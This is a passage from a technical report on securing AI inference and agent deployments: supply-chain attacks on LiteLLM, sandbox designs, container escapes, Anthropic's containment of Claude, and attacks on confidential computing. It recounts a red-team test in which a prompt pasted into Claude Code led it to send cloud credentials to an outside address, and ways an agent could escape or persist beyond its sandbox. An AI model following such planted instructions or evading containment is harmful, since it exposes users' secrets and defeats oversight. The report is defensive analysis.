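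Pinning a version number alone is weaker than pinning a hash. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing password could add a new file to an old release on PyPI. PyPI then began to reject additions to releases older than 14 days (Willison, 2026). Labels on code and container images can also be reassigned to different versions, as Trivy's were. Tetrate, which sells gateway software, reports in *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) that the October malware reached the container images labelled "latest" and "main-stable". Anyone who had pinned an earlier image by its hash would not have received it.

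LiteLLM says its official container image was unaffected in March because it used pinned versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were fetching whatever version was newest. Pinning versions in a lock file protects only the team that uses that file. FutureSearch points out that people who install the team's library can still get the newest LiteLLM version that the library accepts.

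Pinning also preserves old flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers advised users to pin a version known to be safe, such as 1.82.6, or a later one once the team had verified it. The maintainers had checked 1.82.6 for malware, but it contained a flaw in the code that checks API keys. The flaw, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, let an attacker send text that the gateway ran as a database command. Users who followed the advice and kept the same version were exposed when the flaw became public in April.

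A waiting period is a compromise between pinning and always taking the newest version. The installer ignores any release younger than, say, three days, which gives others time to find malware. Three days would have been enough for both LiteLLM attacks, including the October one, which lasted less than a day. The method depends on somebody else installing the package early and noticing a problem. It also delays fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner that lets urgent security updates through. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for such updates by default.

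#### Restricted loading and fewer interfaces

Restricted library loading limits which code a running program can bring in. The operator installs only approved packages, in a folder that the server can read but not change. A list of approved names would not have helped in March, because LiteLLM was approved. Starting Python with the `-S` option would have disabled the `.pth` file in version 1.82.8, but not the code inside the gateway. The option also hides installed packages until the operator adds their folder by hand. For the ZeroMQ flaw, the useful control is a restricted loader like the one for model files.

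Operators can reduce the risk from malicious packages by installing fewer libraries. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the package for using models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM says its software was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service with plain web requests instead of using the package.

Operators can also turn off or restrict interfaces they don't need. An operator whose customers don't need Triton's shared memory feature can have the gateway refuse requests to register memory, which interrupts the attack at its second step. A ZeroMQ connection set to `tcp://*` accepts traffic from every network the machine is on, and Oligo Security advises limiting it to a specific one. The operator cannot remove the connection if the model runs on several machines. Leaving optional features off also helps. A critical flaw that let attackers bypass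 LiteLLM's login affected only installations that had turned on one optional login method.

#### Scanning

A scanner compares the inventory with public records of flaws. For example, OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) lists every version of Triton before 25.07 as affected by one of the Triton flaws. The record appeared two days after NVIDIA's fix, and from then on a scanner could have flagged a server running an affected version within minutes.

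Scanners of this kind can detect only problems that someone has already reported. The record for the malicious LiteLLM packages, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), cites the discoverers' articles, so it came too late to warn the first people who installed the packages. Oligo Security describes the remaining unsafe message code as a known problem without an official record, so a scanner has nothing to match it against.

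The scanner needs protection too. Trivy could reach LiteLLM's publishing passwords because it ran in the same environment as the release step. Dholakia and Jaff decided to run security scans separately, which is a sensible rule for any operator because a scanner doesn't need the publishing passwords to read the software.

### The time left to patch

The flaw in LiteLLM's key check provides a rare measurement of how long operators have to install a fix before attacks begin. The maintainers released the fix on 19 April 2026, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), and published their own advisory the next day. The advisory later entered the global database that many scanners use, and Sysdig, a security company, saw the first attempted attack 36 hours and 7 minutes after that. The attacker already knew how LiteLLM names its database tables and directly targeted the three that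 hold customers' keys, credentials for outside model services and the gateway's settings.

A company that patched once a week would probably have been too late. One that installed new releases daily would have had more than the 36 hours to patch, because the fix came out before the database entry. The figure comes from one company's observations of one flaw, so earlier attacks may have gone unseen. It also doesn't show whether the attacker used AI.

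AI will probably shorten this time. A patch shows which lines of code were wrong, and a model that reads code well can help an attacker work backwards from them to an exploit. AI can also search many projects for the same mistake. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* says the company's AI research bot had recently found other open-source projects with the type of build flaw that attackers used against Trivy. Defenders can use such a bot to warn maintainers, but attackers can build one too. This evidence doesn't show how much faster attacks have become.

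LiteLLM's maintainers are changing how they release fixes for the most severe flaws. In October 2026 they announced a private registry, which LiteLLM (2026) lists as available from 12 November. Organisations with access will get these fixes first, and the public patch and advisory will follow once those organisations have had time to upgrade. Everyone else will run the flawed version for longer, and an attacker who gets into the registry could study the fix before most users know they need it.

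## Isolating the model's processes and tools

An operator waiting for a fix can run the vulnerable program in a sandbox, which restricts the files, system functions and networks the program can reach. This limits what an attacker can gain from the flaw. Agents need a sandbox even when their software has no known flaws, because they run commands that nobody has reviewed. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers and assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, with full control of everything inside the sandbox.

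### Four kinds of boundary

A program can open a file or send data only by making a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, which does the work. The kernel can reach everything on the machine, so an attacker who takes it over can escape any sandbox that relies on it. The four common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much the confined program shares with the host, the machine it runs on.

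The lightest kind of isolation applies operating-system rules to an ordinary process. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files and network ports a process may use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. macOS has a similar feature called Seatbelt. The process still uses the host's kernel and can see the host's files except where a rule forbids it.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines these Linux features in one tool for agents. Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that doesn't depend on what the command will do, such as "write only in this folder". A supervisor process outside the sandbox decides the rest as the command runs, for example whether the network address it tries to reach is on the allowlist. The tool does not protect against flaws in the kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine when hostile customers share a computer.

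A container gives a program its own files, process list and network connections, so it appears to have a machine to itself, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, points out that one kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape its container, and calls for stronger isolation when agents run code they have generated.

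Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls and uses the host's kernel only for what it cannot do itself. An attacker who exploits a flaw in system call handling therefore usually reaches Sentry and needs another flaw to reach the host. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, this protects against most known Linux flaws. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below a full virtual machine because it still relies on the host's operating system. Sentry also lacks some system calls, so gVisor runs fewer programs than Docker, the best-known container software.

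A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called the hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the machine from the host and from other virtual machines. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still find a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices to escape. Firecracker, a hypervisor for very small virtual machines, simulates only a few devices, which leaves less to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026), another sandbox for agents, uses Firecracker because it also starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. Kubernetes users can choose Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in a small virtual machine, but the host must support hardware virtualisation. According to the Kubernetes documentation for agent sandboxes, gVisor doesn't need that support, which helps on rented cloud machines that are already virtual.

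### What isolation costs

| Isolation | Shared with the host | An escape requires | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | The kernel, and all files that no rule forbids | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | About 6 ms (Sandlock) |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw, or a flaw in the software that sets up containers | About 260 ms (Docker) |
| gVisor | The part of the kernel that Sentry uses | A flaw in Sentry and a way past the host's remaining defences | 161 ms |
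| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor, and any folder or device the operator connects | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device | 1,055 ms (Firecracker) |

The times are only roughly comparable because Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and Docker on a workstation, while *Nanvix* (2026) gives the medians for gVisor and Firecracker on a server. Firecracker's time also depends on what counts as a start. Wang and Zheng list it as about 100 milliseconds but don't report testing it themselves, and *Nanvix* measured 69 milliseconds for a variant of Firecracker that started a function already known to the system.

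Start-up time matters most when an agent runs many short commands. Based on the table's figures, an agent that ran 50 commands, each in a new sandbox, would wait a total of about 0.3 seconds for Sandlock, 8 seconds for gVisor and 53 seconds for Firecracker. An operator can avoid most of that delay by keeping one virtual machine for the whole session, although commands in the same session can then interfere with each other. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* advises against keeping a sandbox after the session ends, because one user's session could contaminate the next user's.

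Once a program is running, how much a sandbox slows it depends on what the program does. In Wang and Zheng's tests, the database Redis ran as fast under Sandlock as without a sandbox, but at about 76% of that speed under Docker. Docker added no delay to network messages, while Sandlock raised their round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds because its supervisor had to check each one. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in a healthcare company, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to the time it takes to read files in sequence.

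gVisor's own figures are of limited use here. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no extra cost for raw memory access, but it dates from about 2020. After Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, got different numbers from a disk test, Zach Koopmans replied for the project that gVisor had since changed to a much faster way of intercepting system calls.

Users of an agent notice little of this delay because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. *Airlock* (2026) compared two ways of isolating the same agent on 12 tasks, and model calls took over 70% of the total time. At the healthcare company, one answer from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the few milliseconds added by a network connection made no practical difference.

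### How access to an accelerator weakens a container

A container that runs a model usually needs a GPU, but an ordinary container has neither the device nor its driver files. On machines with NVIDIA chips, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds both while the container starts. Parts of the toolkit run outside the container with high privileges, because they have to change things on the host that the container cannot. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* explains that its GPU software for Kubernetes needs such privileges to access the host's files and devices, restart system services and load kernel modules. An attacker who can influence this software does not need a kernel flaw to escape the container.

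CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw of this type. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to a hook, a small program that the toolkit runs on the host at a fixed point during start-up. The hook ran as a privileged process but inherited its environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start, from the container image. One such setting makes a program load an extra code library. Because the hook also started in the container's own folder, it could load a library that the image's author had put there, and the author's code then ran on the host with full privileges.

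Wiz reported the flaw through a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July. Operators could upgrade to version 1.17.8 of the toolkit or turn off the hook, which made the container compatible with the host's GPU driver. As of 18 July, CISA knew of no exploitation (GCVE, 2025). Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. SC Media says this estimate came from an analysis of more than 100,000 environments.

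The danger was greatest for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, because one customer could reach the others' models and data. Stricter limits on the container's system calls would not have helped, because the hook ran outside the container. If each customer had been given a virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, an attacker would have taken over only their own virtual machine. Wiz therefore advises operators to back up containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. An earlier flaw in the toolkit supports this advice. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that an attacker could escape a container by changing something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it.

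### What Anthropic chose for three products

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. Its May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products* explains these choices, using the company's own figures. Willison (2026), in a comment with the same title, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

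On the chat website claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's servers and isolates customers from one another, as in an ordinary cloud service.

Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer because it needs the files and tools there. Its sandbox restricts what a process can do, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands may read files and may write in the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Anthropic relies on the user to approve exceptions, reasoning that most developers can read a shell command and judge what it will do.

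Cowork does general office work, and most of its users can't be expected to make that judgement. Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their answers, so it ran the first version in a full virtual machine. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the user's computer, Claude's settings folder and one that the user selects. The user can make the selected folder read-only, allow reading and writing, or allow both but block deletion. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they should hold even if the agent gains full control inside the virtual machine.

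### Why users are a weak barrier

The first version of Claude Code had no sandbox. It could read files freely but asked the user for permission before every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

The 93% approval rate shows that users rarely refused requests, but it doesn't by itself show carelessness. Most of the requests may have been harmless, and the company doesn't report how many harmful ones users refused. Still, a user who has just approved thirty requests is likely to approve the next one without reading it. When Anthropic added the sandbox, the number of requests fell by 84%, so a user who used to answer 100 now answers 16. A mistaken approval can also do less damage, because the sandbox still confines most commands.

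Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval roughly twice as often as new users do. They also interrupt it more often when it goes wrong, but they can do so only if they notice. Anthropic has since added an automatic mode in which a second model reviews each action. The second model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic presents the mode as an addition to a sandbox.

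A user can also pass on an attack without knowing it. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, emailed an employee asking for help with a task and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file that holds passwords for Amazon's cloud service and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. A filter for suspicious instructions had little evidence of an attack, because the instruction came from the user. Claude Code's default sandbox would still have let Claude read the file, so the network rule would have had to stop the upload. An operator can add a rule that also stops Claude from reading the file.

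### Boundaries that Anthropic redrew

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking the developer whether they trusted the folder. These files included settings that could contain a command to run at start-up, so an attacker could put such a command in a shared project and wait for somebody to open it. Claude Code now reads these settings only after the developer agrees to trust the folder.

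Cowork's agent loop, the program that sends text to the model and carries out its replies, originally ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working completely. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can now help the user fix a failed start. The company says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems fair for the code, but the loop handles text that an attacker may have written, and a bug in the loop now puts the host at risk.

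Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine. These servers are programs on the user's computer that offer tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol. Some need to work with other programs on the host, such as a database, and updates to the virtual machine kept breaking other servers. Anthropic now treats the servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. Cowork's sandbox does not confine these servers, so administrators have to trust the ones they approve.

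Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a similar gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools, MCP servers or hooks. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a separate tool that applies the same rules to everything. Even then, the operator has to block writes to the folders where Claude Code keeps its settings, because a session could otherwise leave a command there that runs outside the sandbox the next time the program starts.

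A smaller problem was that a file in an approved folder can be a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. The sandbox therefore has to follow the link before it checks whether the linked file's location is allowed.

Strong isolation also hides the agent from defenders. The software that companies often install on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity cannot monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

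### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If a password is not in the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, whether through a bug, a planted instruction or a phishing email. The agent may still need the password to do its job. A broker, a small program outside the sandbox, can hold it and use it on the agent's behalf. The insurer's assistant from the earlier examples could send email this way:

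1. The agent gives the broker a message, an address and a claim number, but no password.
2. The broker checks that the request comes from a current session and that the address matches the one on the claim.
3. It adds the mail account's password and passes the request to the mail server.
4. It tells the agent whether the server accepted the message, and leaves the password out of the reply.

Prasakis built a broker of this kind for the key that the agent uses to reach the model. It runs on the host, intercepts the agent's requests and inserts the key. The key is inside the sandbox only during a first login there, and briefly afterwards until the SideKernel sandbox moves it to the host's password store. Of the five sandboxes Prasakis tested, only SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes kept the agent's own credentials outside, and only Docker Sandboxes could also keep other passwords outside.

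A broker can also issue a weaker credential. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy outside the sandbox keeps the user's key for the code-sharing site GitHub and gives the session a limited one for the code it needs. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives each virtual machine a token for that session. An administrator can cancel the token without locking out the user.

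TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that rates sandbox controls from 0 to 4. A control scores 1 if the confined program can ignore it and 3 if the kernel enforces it permanently. A credential broker scores 4, the same as a small virtual machine, because the credentials it protects are not inside the sandbox.

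That score is for protection against theft. The broker still needs the address check in step 2 to prevent misuse, and it is also new software in a sensitive position. Anthropic found that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up, but a proxy it had written itself let files leave through a permitted address.

### Whether isolation makes agents too limited

Claude on claude.ai can do little damage, but it cannot work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions. A coding agent with those limits could not repair a program on a developer's computer. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. It believes that withholding access now means losing too much valuable work.

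Many developers don't run their coding agents in a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never used one. Of the 33 who had used one, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had not considered one, and only about a quarter said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Lack of interest therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than lost usefulness. The survey was informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so the shares may differ among developers in general.

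A more technical complaint is that some programs are incompatible with isolation, but the evidence has shifted in isolation's favour. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the Chinese technology company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times, fixed the problems they found and say they have essentially closed the compatibility gap. Wang and Zheng ran four common development tools unmodified under Sandlock after giving each one access to its temporary folders, but they have not tested less common tools.

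Supporters of isolation reply that an operator can give an agent little access at first and add what each task needs. In SideKernel, the agent can request a file from elsewhere on the computer, and the file enters the sandbox only if the user approves. *Tracekit Box* controls, file by file, which of the agent's changes reach the host. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) runs three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, each with its own permissions.

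Access can also change during a task. An agent that installs a software package needs network access to download it, but not to run the tests afterwards. Sandlock can detect when the test program starts and withdraw that access for the rest of the run. It can also split a task into stages with different permissions. The insurer could let one stage read the claim file without network access and pass a summary to a second stage, which can send email but cannot open the file.

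Somebody has to decide what each task needs. If the user approves every file, the requests pile up, as they did in Claude Code. If a developer sets the permissions in advance, the user has fewer decisions to make, but the developer has to divide the task correctly. Sandlock enforces the division but doesn't check whether it is correct, or check the data that one stage passes to the next. A claimant's letter can still mislead the first stage into writing a false amount in the summary, which the second stage will email to the customer.

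## Hardware protection: encrypted memory, attestation and shared accelerators

A sandbox protects a machine from the program inside it, but whoever controls the machine's kernel or hypervisor can normally read the memory of everything that runs on top of it. If the insurer from the earlier examples processes its customers' claims on a rented server, the cloud company's administrators can read those claims, and so can an intruder who takes over an administrator's account. Some processors can keep a program's memory secret even from the people who run the machine, by encrypting the memory and signing evidence of which software is running.

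### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Data is called "at rest" when it is stored on a disk, "in transit" when it is moving over a network and "in use" when a processor is computing with it. Operators routinely encrypt disks and network connections, because data can be stored and sent without being decrypted.

An inference server has to decrypt the model's weights and the prompt before using them, which leaves both unencrypted in memory. This is because calculations on data protected by ordinary encryption don't give usable results. For example, multiplying an input of 6 by a weight of 0.5 should give 3, but the encrypted forms of 6 and 0.5 look like random numbers, and multiplying them gives a number that decrypts to nonsense.

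Unencrypted data in memory is exposed to anyone with physical access to the hardware. *YAVIN* (2026), which proposes a design for secure computing inside memory chips, lists attacks such as probing the connection between processor and memory, reading the chips soon after a shutdown, and tampering with their contents. Intel and AMD build an encryption engine into the processor's memory controller, so that data is unencrypted only inside the processor. Anyone who probes the connection or removes a memory chip then finds encrypted data.

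The encryption engine alone does not stop a hostile kernel from reading memory, because it decrypts pages for the kernel as it would for any other program. In a trusted execution environment, the processor also blocks the kernel, the hypervisor and other customers from reading the protected pages.

Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single application. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX protect whole virtual machines, and SEV encrypts each one with its own key. An enclave contains little code that could have a flaw, but developers have to adapt their programs to it. A confidential virtual machine runs an ordinary inference server unchanged, though a bug in its kernel can still expose the data.

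Most of a large model's arithmetic happens on a GPU, outside the CPU's protection. Smith and Ingram cite an attack in which someone with physical access to a GPU copied entire models from the unencrypted traffic on the PCIe bus. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that prevents this. The GPU and the confidential virtual machine agree on a key and encrypt their traffic over the bus, and the GPU blocks the host from reading its memory. The H100 does not encrypt the data in its memory chips, but they sit in the same package as the GPU's processor, where attaching a probe is much harder.

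### A confidential request, step by step

Suppose the insurer licenses a model from a developer and runs it on a server rented from a cloud company. The developer does not want the cloud company to copy the weights, and the insurer does not want the company to read the claims. The developer stores the encrypted weights on the rented server and keeps the key on its own key server.

1. The confidential virtual machine starts. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, which is called the measurement.
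2. The inference server creates a new pair of keys inside the protected memory. It asks the developer's key server for a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor writes a report with the measurement, its own firmware version, the random number and a hash of the inference server's public key. It signs the report with a key that only this chip should have. The GPU signs a similar report about its own firmware and settings.
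4. The key server checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. It rejects outdated firmware and compares the measurement with a list of software that the developer has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key for the weights with the inference server's public key and sends it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU over the encrypted bus.
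6. The insurer's client makes the same checks with a random number of its own, then encrypts the claim file so that only this inference server can read it. The model runs in protected memory, and the server encrypts the answer before sending it back.

This signed evidence is called attestation. The random number stops an attacker from presenting an old report. The hash of the public key stops an attacker from attaching their own key to a genuine report and receiving the secrets in the server's place. If a cloud administrator adds a program that records prompts, the measurement changes and the key server does not release the key.

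Like a signature on a model file, the measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Every patch changes the measurement, so the developer and the insurer must approve the new version before the patched server can obtain its keys. They must also remove the old version from their lists, or the operator could restart the flawed software and still pass attestation.

Attestation does not control what an approved program does with the data. If the insurer's assistant follows an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter and emails a file to a stranger, the hardware protects the file only until the assistant sends it.

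### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in a consumer service. Its phones and computers run small models themselves and send harder requests to servers that Apple described in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024). The servers use Apple's chips and start only software that Apple has signed. They keep no user data after answering a request, and the software includes no remote login that would let Apple's engineers look at a running request.

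A user cannot easily check such promises, so Apple publishes its server software and records each version's measurement in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurement appears in the log. An outside company relays the request and hides the device's internet address, which makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

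Researchers can check the published software for a version that stores prompts. This is a stronger safeguard than a privacy policy, but users still have to trust Apple to a large extent, because it designs the chips, issues their certificates and runs the data centres. If Apple certified a chip that signed false reports, the log would not reveal this.

### What confidential inference costs

Protected memory slows every computer, but it slows language models less than many engineers expect. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in Intel's protected environments. Throughput fell by less than 10%, and the delay for users rose by less than 20%. On an H100 GPU in confidential mode, throughput fell by 4 to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs.

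Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, with an overhead of about 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The researchers work for Phala Network, which offers confidential computing, but the result fits how the hardware works.

The GPU calculates at its normal speed, and most of the extra work is encrypting data that crosses the bus. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, at four bytes each, takes only 8 kilobytes. A larger model spends more time calculating per byte transferred, so encryption takes a smaller share of the total time. A larger batch has a similar effect because one transfer can serve many users.

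Encryption slows a server more when the server moves a lot of data. A 70-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes. If encryption cut the bus speed from 50 to 5 gigabytes per second, loading the model would take 28 seconds instead of about 3. The slowdown would be much more than 7% for an operator who often switches between models, or who keeps part of a model in main memory because the GPU is too small.

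### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted values without decrypting them. In a toy version, the insurer hides the number 6 by adding a secret 100 and hides 3 by adding a secret 200. The server adds 106 and 203 and returns 309 without learning either number. The insurer then subtracts 300 and gets 9.

Real schemes can multiply as well, but they are far more complicated. They replace numbers with long polynomials and add random noise to hide the content. The noise grows with every multiplication, so the server regularly has to run a computationally intensive step to reduce it. A language model also uses functions that do not consist of additions and multiplications, so the server has to approximate them.

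Computing with homomorphic encryption is often thousands of times slower than ordinary arithmetic. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take about 10.7 seconds with a 7% overhead, but more than a day with a 10,000-fold slowdown. Homomorphic encryption is therefore better suited to small calculations. Apple, for example, uses it to let iPhones look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server.

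With this method, the customer does not have to trust the server's hardware to keep the data secret, because someone who opens the machine and records every signal finds only encrypted data. By itself, however, the method does not show that the server used the right model or calculated correctly.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, three attacks showed how much that advantage matters. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

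| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | Affected hardware | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Protected memory, which the attacker can read and change |
| WireTap | The server's memory slots | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | The server's memory slots and its operating-system kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Attestation keys and other secrets in protected memory |

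KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 of equipment, in an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM with software updates, but the Battering RAM device gets past those fixes. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity because it changes how memory responds, whereas WireTap only observes and mostly breaks confidentiality. Hobbyists can build the WireTap device from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

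*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to newer servers. It notes that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, whereas the team built theirs for under $1,000 using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker must also take over the operating-system kernel. A dishonest operator already controls the kernel, but someone with only physical access to the server, such as a cleaner, does not.

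#### Why the encryption gives so much away

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processor encrypts each piece of data using only a key and the data's memory address, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still recognise repetitions and, when only a few values are possible, work out which value each encrypted result represents.

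Intel's older consumer version of SGX avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The older design would not have worked for large models, because a 140-gigabyte model is more than 270 times the 512-megabyte limit.

#### Why forged reports are worse than stolen data

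An attacker who extracts a server's attestation key can sign reports for other machines, including machines with no protection, whereas reading the server's memory exposes only the secrets on that server. Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from a fully up-to-date Intel server and could then forge any SGX or TDX report.

The researchers used the forged reports to pass a check in software that relies on NVIDIA's confidential mode. The software ties a GPU to a protected virtual machine, so they could present the GPU attestation of a different computer as their own. Their programs, including a chat interface for a language model, passed the check while running without protection.

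The insurer could lose its data this way even if nobody touched its usual server. A dishonest hosting company could buy one genuine server, extract the key in its own workshop and use it to sign reports for a hundred ordinary machines. The insurer's client software would accept the reports and send the claim files to those machines.

#### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope for Intel's products. In an earlier reply about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel declined to give the weaknesses CVE numbers, the identifiers used in public databases of flaws, but mentioned an optional integrity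 mode as additional protection.

The manufacturers had stated this limit before the attacks, so their replies are consistent. But many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator, who has the best physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues found this contradiction especially in blockchain networks, which let strangers join with their own servers based on an attestation report.

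A fix would require new hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it cannot change the encryption engine with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. Meanwhile, customers can check where a server is. Some services now accept attestation reports only from processors known to be in a guarded data centre, and reject all others even if the signature is valid. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it controls, in a form that works across different manufacturers' trusted execution environments.

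To rely on these checks, the insurer has to trust the data centre to guard its servers well, which is some of the trust that attestation was supposed to replace. The hardware still protects the insurer against other customers, network intruders and administrators who never enter the building.

Physical security does not stop every attack on attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors from 2021. They ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip, then read the secret from its fuses. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it can sign reports that list newer firmware than the server runs. The factory sets the fuses permanently, so an update cannot replace a leaked secret. The operator of a key server can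 respond by rejecting reports from Milan processors.

Better designs may take years to develop. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI security research. They considered confidential computing highly important but did not expect spending $10 million on it over two years to achieve much. Each expert rated only a few areas, so the result is a rough indication.

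### Memory errors on shared GPUs

A customer who can run a program on the same chip as somebody else can disturb memory without physical access. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been a known danger for ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

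In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to show a Rowhammer attack on a separate NVIDIA graphics card. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and assumed that attacker and victim take turns using it. They could flip eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested.

Changing just one of these eight bits, out of 48 gigabytes, is enough to do harm. The researchers attacked five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Some of the bits in each weight form the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That huge value then spreads through the rest of the calculation.

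The researchers tried four of the eight bits, with 50 attempts for each model. Two of the bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight. In the worst attempt, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.02%. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 71% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The other two bits changed only a weight's less important digits and had almost no effect. The attack also did not work on 32-bit weights, because none of the bits found lined up with their highest exponent bit.

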